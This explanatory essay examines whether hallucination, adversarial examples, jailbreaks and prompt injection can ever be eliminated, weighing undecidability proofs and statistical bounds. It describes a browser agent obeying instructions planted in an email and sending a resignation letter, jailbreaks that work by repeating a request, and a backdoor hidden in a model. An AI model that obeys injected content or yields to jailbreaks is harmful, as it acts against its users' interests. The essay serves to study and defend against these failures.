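# Whether jailbreaks, adversarial examples, hallucination and prompt injection can be eliminated, and what follows for deployment

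## The four failures and the meanings of "irreducible"

Developers have spent years reducing certain mistakes in AI systems without eliminating them. Chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. Image recognisers misread pictures that someone has altered slightly, and assistants with access to a person's email sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's message. Researchers, AI companies and security agencies have said that several such failures will never be eliminated, and some researchers have published proofs. These claims differ a good deal in meaning, and anyone who treats them as the same will misjudge which systems are safe to use.

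This section concerns two kinds of system, classifiers and language models. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as showing a stop sign or a speed-limit sign. A language model produces text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Its output usually involves chance, so the same question may get different answers. Companies also combine the two, using a small classifier to monitor a language model's conversations and block those that look dangerous. People in the field call a language model an agent when it has tools that let it do things like browse the web, send email or run code.

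### The failures

A *hallucination* is a definite statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported. For example, a chatbot asked for a court ruling that backs an argument might give a case name, year and page number for a ruling that no court ever made. The model could instead have said "I don't know", which is called *abstention*, but abstaining can also withhold correct answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions when it could not look up the answers. As a result, it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

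An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The standard illustration is a stop sign that a car's vision system mistakes for a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among the well-known cases, along with glasses that make a security system misidentify the wearer.

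A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a teenager asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, is refused, and tries other approaches until the chatbot explains. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which yield only one answer, from the *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours.

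*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that adversarial examples in images and sound often rely on changes too small for a person to notice, whereas attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, mostly work through meaning and context. A theorem about small changes to a picture therefore does not carry over to text without further argument.

*Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in content a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then follows against its user's interest. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the agent followed instructions in an email that an attacker had planted in the inbox, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Unlike in a jailbreak,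 where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and the attacker takes no part in the conversation.

Most hallucination arises unintentionally in ordinary use, while the other three failures require an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same distinction when they exclude plain inaccuracy from the study of attacks, but there are exceptions on both sides. An attacker may try to make a model state falsehoods. And *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model that refuses a harmful request once may grant the identical request on a later try, so some jailbreaking takes little more than repeating the request.

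The distinction mostly affects how to interpret a percentage. A *failure rate* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the system fails. For hallucination, the natural distribution is the questions people actually ask. An *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and searches for inputs that defeat it, does not draw from a distribution and may send only an input that would almost never appear in normal traffic.

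### What "cannot be eliminated" may mean

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, contains the remark that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". The first commenter asked how anyone knew this, objecting that the paper behind the remark was about jailbreaks. The commenter added that even if present language models will always have some confusion about which text to trust, a different architecture might not.

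An *irreducible failure* is a failure that no system in a stated class can avoid under stated conditions. When people repeat the claim that a failure is irreducible, they tend to leave out the class and the conditions, and the claim could then mean any of four things.

It could mean that there is always some input that fails. A theorem of this sort is a *worst-case result*, which proves that a bad input exists but not how often such inputs occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) starts from earlier proofs that any language model will hallucinate on an infinite set of inputs, whatever its training data and design. It also proves that, with training data of sufficient quality and quantity, the probability of hallucination can become negligible. The two results are compatible because an infinite set can be vanishingly sparse. For example, there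 are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten of them are among the first billion whole numbers.

A stronger claim is that the failure rate in use stays above zero, which requires that people actually send some of the inputs that fail. "Above zero" may mean that developers can push the rate as low as they like without reaching zero, or that there is a floor, say 2%, that no amount of work can get beneath. Only a floor would be new information to a hospital or a law firm. The 2025 theorem counts against a floor for hallucination, but this depends heavily on its proviso about data, so it gives no such assurance to a developer whose good data run out early.

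Security people usually have a third claim in mind, that an attacker with a given budget of attempts, money, time, skill or access to the model's inner workings will find a failure. A bad input can exist without such an attacker being able to find it. Every locked account has some string of characters that opens it, but a long random password still protects the account because it takes too long to guess. Vassilev and colleagues argue similarly that testing AI systems is worthwhile despite the theoretical limits, because it can close off many routes and so raise the effort of an attack beyond what most would-be attackers can manage. They add that an organisation may need more than testing for high-stakes uses.

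The last ambiguity, which applies to each of the other claims, is whether every possible design fails or only the present one. The theorem about infinite sets covers every language model, but much of the pessimism about prompt injection is about current designs. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub, a researcher at University College London, who says the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". It also quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who objects that people are giving authority to a system without strong isolation or a clear permission model. Both are criticizing a design, which engineers can change, at least in principle.

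The companies' own statements are harder to classify. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic has said that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any AI model. These are forecasts by firms that know the problem well, but they are not theorems and don't include failure rates.

If a system fails in use at a rate above zero, or if an attacker can find a failure, then some input makes it fail. But we can't infer from the existence of a failing input how often the system fails in use or whether an attacker can find a failure. The claim that a failing input exists is therefore the weakest and the easiest to prove, and people may be tempted to prove only that and then write as if they had proved the others.

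### Small rates and many attempts

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who tries 1,000 times, the chance that every attempt fails is about 1 in 23,000.

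| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The 63% recurs because it is roughly any attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1/p attempts. If a defence cuts the success rate tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance. That is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a script may make the extra attempts within minutes unless the service blocks accounts that keep trying.

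A person who asks 100 questions of a model that hallucinates on 1% of them can expect about one false answer, on a subject that nobody chose and that may well be trivial. An attacker whose attempts succeed 1% of the time chooses the target, can fail 99 times with little consequence, and needs to succeed only once. A failure rate that is tolerable in a reference tool can therefore be unacceptable in a security measure.

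Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Schneier on Security gives results from a prompt-injection benchmark for one attempt and for fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the success rate rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with fifteen, while the formula would predict about 38%. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, while the formula would predict about 3%.

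The likely reason is that a benchmark averages over easy and hard targets, and repetition helps little against the hard ones. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed against 1% of targets and never against the rest, so the success rate is 1% on the first attempt and still 1% after a thousand. Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from each refusal and can do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The 63% is best taken as a reference point. How much persistence helps against a particular system has to be measured at several numbers of attempts.

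### Five questions for any result

Most disputes about whether a failure is irreducible depend on something one side has left unstated. Five questions reveal it, and they apply to both theorems and tests.

1. *Which systems does the result cover?* It may be a model on its own, a model with its safeguards, or a product in one particular setting. VentureBeat reported prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, in two settings. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts got through, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards on). "Opus 4.6 is vulnerable to prompt injection" is hardly a claim at all until one adds where the model is working.

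2. *What counts as a failure?* *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* scored the same attack, which consisted of asking unchanged requests several times, by different rules. A check that looked only for phrases of refusal gave a success rate of 100%. When a language model judged whether the answers were really harmful, the rate was 50%, and an informal reading by the researchers put it at 42%.

3. *Over which inputs?* A theorem may range over every possible string of text, including strings that no one will ever type. A failure rate needs a distribution. A benchmark offers something else again, a collection that researchers picked for a purpose. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. That is a sensible way to probe safeguards, and it gives no estimate of how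 many everyday conversations go wrong.

4. *Against what attacker?* There may be none, or one who replays a fixed list of old attacks, or an adaptive one, and the number of attempts belongs to the description. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the order of two attacks, so that the weaker one came out stronger. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries a kind of attack that their designers did not foresee.

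5. *What are its escape conditions?* An *escape condition* is a change to the system or task that makes an impossibility proof no longer apply. Every such proof has premises, and some of them are things a developer could give up. A system that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, so any proof that hallucination is inevitable must somewhere require the system to answer. Dropping that requirement defeats the proof, at a cost in *coverage*, the share of questions to which the system gives a definite answer. Whether the escape is worth taking depends on how much coverage it uses up.

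## Rice's theorem and the undecidability proofs

The broadest claims that AI failures cannot be eliminated rest on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published in 1953. The theorem rules out a certain kind of general check on programs, but it leaves open whether any given program has a fault. Several papers use it, or the older result behind it, to argue that nobody can make AI systems safe or truthful. When these arguments go wrong, the mistake is usually to infer that a failure will happen because no general check for it exists.

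### What Rice proved

The programs in a language that can express any computation can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Program x, run on a computer with unlimited memory, computes a function φₓ. Such functions are called *partial computable functions* because they may have no value for some inputs, on which the program runs for ever without answering. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives Rice's theorem in this form: if P is a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them, then the set of programs x for which φₓ belongs to P is undecidable.

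P stands for a property, such as never printing a certain forbidden sentence. Because P is a set of functions, the property has to be *semantic*, meaning that it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Having at most 100 states in its description is not a semantic property of a program, and a checker can test for it by counting. The property also has to be *non-trivial*, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. *Undecidable* means that no algorithm stops on every program and gives the right yes or no. An algorithm may still be right about many programs, but it will err or never answer on others.

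The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for whether a program prints the forbidden sentence. For any program A and input w, we can write a program T that ignores its own input, runs A on w, discards the result, and then prints the forbidden sentence. T prints the sentence if A stops on w, and prints nothing if A runs forever. Running the checker on T would therefore tell us whether A stops on w. Since this works for every A and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. For other properties, only T's last step changes. If a program that never answers lacks the property, T finishes by running a program that has it, and vice versa.

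For example, A could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. T is then a program of a few lines, but a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to correctly approve or reject it.

### How the theorem came to be about AI

A trained model, together with the code that runs it, is a program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this and assumes a "judge", a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. The paper calls a model aligned if the judge would approve its output for every possible input. This property is semantic and non-trivial, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned in this sense.

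They also give a more direct argument. Suppose a verifier exists. Someone can then build a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model misbehaves on some input if the verifier approves it and behaves well on every input if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier is wrong about this model either way.

In the published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) call "arbitrary" the keyword. They conclude that if nobody can certify a finished model of unknown construction, developers should build models from parts and operations that already have proofs, which would let them make infinitely many provably aligned systems.

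Gumbau Mezquita's paper is much more pessimistic. It answers the objection that real computers are finite with a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. A safety guarantee that covers finite hardware of every possible size is therefore also impossible. The paper then considers systems that rewrite themselves. It treats rewriting as a function from programs to programs and proves, under some conditions on that function, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether one rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. The paper concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that using one AI to supervise another only shifts the problem to the supervisor.

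The conclusion about changing systems goes further than the theorem justifies. The theorem shows that no single algorithm can correctly classify every self-modifying program as safe or unsafe, but many individual programs are still easy to certify. For example, a system might reply only from a table of approved answers and add another approved answer every night. It never stops changing, yet a two-line argument shows that it never becomes unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar approach, which limits the rewriting to a small set of permitted changes but also somewhat restricts what the system can become.

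*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI will behave in undecidable and therefore unpredictable ways. But undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. The question of whether one particular system will ever print a forbidden sentence has an answer, and someone may well find a proof of it.

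### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem does establish an irreducible failure, but the systems that cannot avoid it are checkers, and the failure is a wrong or missing verdict. The theorem is compatible with a world in which every AI system anyone ever builds is perfectly safe. (A program that answers "no" to everything is safe by most standards, and proving it takes one line.)

The theorem also allows a checker to refuse whatever it cannot prove. Compilers for many programming languages reject any program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run without trouble, and programmers put up with it. In the AI counterpart, *proof-carrying code*, the system must attach a formal proof of safety to an action before taking it, and a simple program checks the proof. Checking a proof is quick even when finding one is hard. Gumbau Mezquita points out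 that the system then cannot take any legitimate action whose proof is too long or too difficult.

Melo and colleagues get around the theorem another way, by checking each output instead of the model. Their method runs the judge on every output and replaces any that the judge rejects with a stock reply that it accepts. If the model always halts, the combination of model and judge is then aligned by construction, however badly the model itself behaves. Whether the model alone is aligned is still undecidable in general, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the answer.

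The judge is what matters instead, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. For jailbreaks, it is almost the whole difficulty. Nobody has a formula for "harmful answer", so developers train classifiers to recognise harmful answers, and the classifiers make mistakes. Rice's theorem can also apply directly to the judge's task. If the model's output is software, whether it will do damage when run is a semantic property of a program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide at the moment of action whether the action will cause harm. A judge can still refuse whatever it cannot clear, but it will then refuse a lot of harmless software.

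### Finite models and the cost of checking

The theorem needs unlimited memory or unlimited inputs, and a deployed model has neither. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each step and then stops. Melo and colleagues note that if its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A checker could run the network on every one and apply the judge to each result, so alignment in their sense is decidable for such a network.

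Suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that it reads and writes), that its prompts are at most 1,000 tokens long, that its replies have a maximum length, and that it is deterministic, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. It then has about 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible prompts. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10^36. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess as an example of a problem that is finite but infeasible to solve, and chess has only about 10^44 positions.

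Melo and colleagues observe that a model that always stops may become part of an agent that doesn't, if an outer program keeps feeding the model's outputs back to it as inputs. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. There would be perhaps 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. This makes the system's properties decidable, but they note that it doesn't make the system aligned.

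A checker can sometimes avoid testing every input by exploiting a network's structure. Many networks behave linearly within each of a large number of regions, and examining the regions can take less work than examining every input. The hardness results concern how far such methods can go. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Agarwal (2026) showed that deciding whether a feed-forward network has a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard. In a feed-forward network, information passes from input to output without loops. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Unless P = NP, no method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case.

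In outline, checking whether a neural network can ever give an unsafe output is hard because a fast checker could also quickly solve satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether any setting of a logical formula's n true-or-false variables makes the formula true, and there are 2^n settings to consider. Artificial neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so for any formula one can build a network that takes n zeros and ones and outputs 1 exactly when they make the formula true. If an output of 1 counts as unsafe, the network can give an unsafe output exactly when the formula has a solution.

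Gumbau Mezquita derives a still higher barrier, PSPACE-hardness, for specifications rich enough to describe a self-improving system in one fixed environment. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time.

These are again worst-case results, but here the worst case is over networks and specifications. They imply that no fast method works for all networks. The network a company wants to deploy may be an easy case or a hard one, and the theorems don't help to tell which. Hardware engineers routinely use model checking, even though its general problem is PSPACE-complete, because the designs they care about are often much easier than the worst cases. Expecting the same of large language models would be rash, but that is an engineering judgement that no theorem settles.

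*The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses cryptography to construct a model with a trap hidden behind a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. It then argues that an alignment procedure which leaves the model's capabilities intact can leave the trap in place and just as hard to find. A developer who fears sabotage has reason to worry about this, but it remains unknown how much computation it takes to check a model that nobody has sabotaged.

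In practice, developers test a sample of prompts, which supports a statistical claim. If a model handles a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on that kind of use is below about three in a million. But for every finite set of tests, some program passes all of them and fails on everything else. Gumbau Mezquita proves a version of this for systems that change between rounds of testing, and grants that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. An adaptive attacker, however, deliberately looks for failures outside the tested region.

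### A ground truth for every model to get wrong

The results so far limit what anyone can know about a model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) instead claim, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that every model must hallucinate.

Xu and colleagues work in a simplified world where each question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). The function f, called the *ground truth*, is computable. A developer trains a model on as many pairs of questions and correct answers as they like, and the model passes through a series of states as it learns. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every one of those states gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues ask whether any training procedure can, for every computable f, eventually reach a state without errors.

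Their proof that none can is a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, counting every state of training as a separate model, and a list of all possible questions. The table shows how a few of the models answer a few of the questions, with numbers for answers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
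|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | **5** | 8 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | **6** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The ground truth in the bottom row is the diagonal with one added to each entry. Model 0 is therefore wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on for every model in the list. If some program can generate the list, the ground truth is computable, because we can run model i on question i and add one to the answer. All current language models belong to such a list.

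A single wrong answer per model would matter little, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. They choose a correct answer to question i that differs from the answers of models 0 through i. Model k is then wrong about question k and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. They then apply the argument to a list of a single model's training states. This shows that for any computable model, whatever its architecture and training, there is a computable ground truth on which it makes infinitely many errors at every stage of its training.

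The theorem shows that for each model there is some ground truth that the model gets wrong. No single computable ground truth f can make every model err, because some program computes f, and that program is a model that never errs about f. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* constructs a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often, and that ground truth must therefore be uncomputable.

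In the proof, the correct answer to question 17 is defined as something that model 17 does not say. But nobody arranged the facts of the real world to contradict a model. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, "hallucination of LLMs cannot be eliminated in the real world". This seems to confuse the existence of some ground truth that models get wrong with their getting the actual one wrong. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator, which also fails to compute some computable function, but no one concludes from this that calculators get sums wrong.

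On a more modest reading, the theorem limits what a model can learn from examples. No model that learns only from pairs of questions and answers can learn every computable truth, because the examples it has seen never fully determine the answers to questions it hasn't seen. As a special case, Xu and colleagues show that for every model there is some computable ordering, of the kind used to rank films or songs, on which the model keeps getting new comparisons wrong after training on old ones.

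The paper also lists natural problems that are beyond a model's computing power. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 50 there are more than 10^15 strings, and no model whose running time grows polynomially can write them all once n is large enough. Another is to decide statements in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, where the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential. These problems are better evidence than the diagonal construction because their ground truth is real. However, a model can fail at a task without hallucinating, for example by replying that the list is too long to write. Taken strictly, the paper's definition counts even that reply as a hallucination, since it differs from f(s), although the paper's discussion exempts abstention.

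Xu and colleagues note that their theorem for individual models no longer applies when a model gets information about f from somewhere other than its training pairs, such as a database or a search engine. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, develop this idea by treating retrieval as an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions which may be beyond any algorithm. They prove that a model with an oracle escapes the impossibility completely. But a real search engine returns some pages with mistakes in them, and the model may misread the pages that are right. So although the theorem doesn't apply to a system with retrieval, how much retrieval reduces hallucination has to be measured.

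Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, and they call this a direct corollary. The advice may be sound, but it does not follow from the theorem, which gives no failure rate for the actual world, unlike the bound that Kalai and Vempala proved at about the same time for calibrated language models.

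### The argument from halting

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, reach the same conclusion using the halting problem. They go further than Xu and colleagues, claiming that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting training data to the final fact-check, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination.

Their central argument starts from an earlier result that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. If a procedure could always predict whether such a model will stop on a given prompt, it could solve the halting problem. This step is correct if the model has unlimited memory. Banerjee and colleagues then reason that a model that cannot determine in advance how long its output will be cannot determine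 what it will generate, and so may generate anything, including falsehoods.

The last steps don't follow, because unpredictable length doesn't imply unreliable content. For example, a program could print true sums, "1 + 1 = 2" and then "1 + 2 = 3" and so on, while some arbitrary calculation runs in the background, and stop when the calculation stops. No general method can predict which programs of this kind will finish, yet none of them prints anything false. The first premise also fails in actual products, because developers cut off a model's output after a fixed number of steps, as Melo and colleagues note.

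The paper's proof about retrieval, the "needle in a haystack" problem, has a flaw. Banerjee and colleagues represent a model that finds the right fact as a machine that accepts only the correct string. They then suppose that a procedure can recognise such machines, and use it to decide whether an arbitrary machine accepts a string x. But if the machine accepts x and other strings too, the procedure answers "no", and they wrongly conclude that the machine rejects x. The proof is easily repaired by first modifying the machine so that it rejects every string other than x. The repaired proof shows that no algorithm can recognise, among all machines, those that accept exactly the right string. This is another limit on checkers. A model may still retrieve the right fact every time, even if nobody has an algorithm that certifies it.

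As an illustration, Banerjee and colleagues asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a text with markers counting the words remaining, going back without limit, so that a complete answer would have no beginning. The chatbots produced finite output, which the paper treats as confirmation. But a chatbot could have truthfully replied that the task has no finite answer.

Random sampling is a simpler reason to expect a non-zero probability of falsehood. Many models choose each token at random from a distribution that gives every token at least a tiny chance, so they can in principle produce any text. A developer can remove this source of error by having the model always choose the most likely token. The model may still be wrong, but for reasons unrelated to undecidability.

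### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang give the best reply to the diagonal proofs. They accept the proofs in full and ask how probable the failing inputs are.

Suppose that people send a model questions of every length, and that questions of k characters have a total probability of 2^−k (one half for one character, one quarter for two, and so on). Suppose also that the model is wrong about every question longer than 20 characters. It then fails on all but finitely many questions, but the probability that a user sends one longer than 20 characters is 2^−21 + 2^−22 + … = 2^−20, or about one in a million.

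Suzuki and colleagues prove that something like this is achievable with enough good training data, whatever the ground truth and the distribution of questions. The proof uses a very simple method, which memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, the memorised questions cover nearly everything people ask.

The memoriser may need to have seen nearly every possible string, and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this exponential growth in the data needed as strings get longer. For any method with too little data, there is a ground truth and a distribution of questions on which its average error is at least one half. To do better, a method has to exploit regularities in language and in the facts, as real models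 presumably do, but the proof deliberately assumes no such regularities.

This makes the positive theorem about as remote from practice as the negative one. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, never the diagonal argument. They seem right to rule out the diagonal argument, but blaming the data or the algorithm is less reassuring than it appears, because under the paper's own assumptions the data that would fix the problem could not exist. Suzuki and colleagues also compare the situation to data compression, where engineers accept schemes that fail on many possible messages as long as the combined probability of those messages is low enough.

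The comparison holds only if nobody chooses messages to make the model fail. In the example above, an attacker who knows the model's weakness can send a 21-character question and succeed every time. The proof also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A negligible probability of failure therefore largely addresses worries about hallucination in everyday use, but does little to address jailbreaks and prompt injection.

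### What abstention costs

The simplest impossibility proofs do not apply to a system that can abstain, but abstaining reduces its coverage. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies how much a system can answer without error when it may reply Yes, No or Abstain. Imamura calls such a system *sound* if its Yes and No answers are never false.

A small construction shows why soundness and coverage conflict. Suppose a system F always replies in finite time to questions of the form "Does program x, given its own text as input, print Yes?" We can then write a program D that takes the text of any program and sends F the question about that program. D prints No if F replies Yes, and prints Yes if F replies No or abstains. When the question is about D itself, F is therefore wrong whether it replies Yes or No. F can stay sound only by abstaining, but then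 D prints Yes, so F has failed to give a true answer that anyone could have found by running D. A developer may add D to F as a special case, but the same construction produces a new D for the improved system.

The general notion is *computable inseparability*. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no computable set contains all of the first and none of the second. The programs that print Yes when given their own text and those that print No form such a pair. If a system answered Yes to every question in one set and No to every question in the other, the questions it answered Yes to would form a computable set separating the two. No such set exists, so the system can't exist either. Imamura presents this as an application of classical results and claims no new theorem of computability theory.

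His main example comes from mathematics. In any consistent formal theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, the provable statements and the refutable statements are computably inseparable. This means that no system that always replies in finite time can answer Yes to every provable statement and No to every refutable one. A program can find the proof or refutation of any such statement by searching through all possible proofs in order, but the search never ends for statements that the theory leaves undecided. A system that always replies therefore needs a rule for stopping the search, and any computable rule that ends every search will sometimes stop before finding a proof or refutation that exists.

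This result does not apply to a system that is allowed to search forever. Such a system answers every provable or refutable statement correctly and never replies to the rest, though Imamura shows that a similar obstacle returns for harder pairs of sets. The exception is of little practical use, because a user cannot tell a long search from an endless one.

The theorem does not determine how much coverage a system must give up in practice to be sound. The questions it must decline could be rare curiosities like the one about D, or they could include things people want to know. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of questions, because in principle a table of correct answers covers them. Nor does it apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, where an algorithm can answer every question correctly, although Imamura adds that this possibility "says nothing about whether a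 deployed LLM will do so".

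## Statistical lower bounds on hallucination

Unlike computability proofs, statistical proofs can give a failure rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate at which certain language models should state falsehoods, which anyone with the training data can estimate. Despite the title, they warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to *base models*, which have been trained only to predict text (*pretraining*) and have not had the further training (*post-training*) that commercial models go through.

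### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from other facts. Their example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules can get a new sum right.

The setting is easier for the model than real conditions. The training texts contain no errors, each text states at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. Real error rates should therefore be higher, if anything.

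The proof combines two older ideas. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source of the training data is not already in the data. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates this probability as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If an item is removed at random from the sample, it will be absent from the rest if and only if it appeared once. The share of such items is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen item would have been new if it had been drawn last, and the next item should be new with about the same probability.

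The other idea is *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements that it produces with probability z each have, on average, probability z in the source of the training data. This is a weak requirement, since even a model that produced every possible statement equally often would meet it.

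Suppose the missing mass is 20%. The facts in the training data make up 80% of what the source produces, and a calibrated model can't assign them much more probability than that. About 20% of its output must therefore be statements that are not in that data. A few may be true, but the model can't distinguish them from the false candidates, which are far more numerous. Wilkins, for example, ate only one of the thousands of possible lunches that Tuesday. So nearly all of that 20% is false.

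In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with at least 99% probability for n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The derivation also assumes regularity, meaning that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption somewhat, but it still fails for people with fixed habits, since a model can learn that someone eats the same lunch every day.

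The bound does not explain why chatbots have often invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Few titles of books and papers should appear only once in the training data, because authors, universities and indexes all repeat them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. More training data should help with arbitrary facts, but perhaps slowly. In many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, and developers deliberately remove duplicates from their data.

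### The birthday example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer prompts and to training data that include "I don't know". They illustrate it with birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. For questions with a single correct date, their theorem gives, again with 99% probability:

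error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

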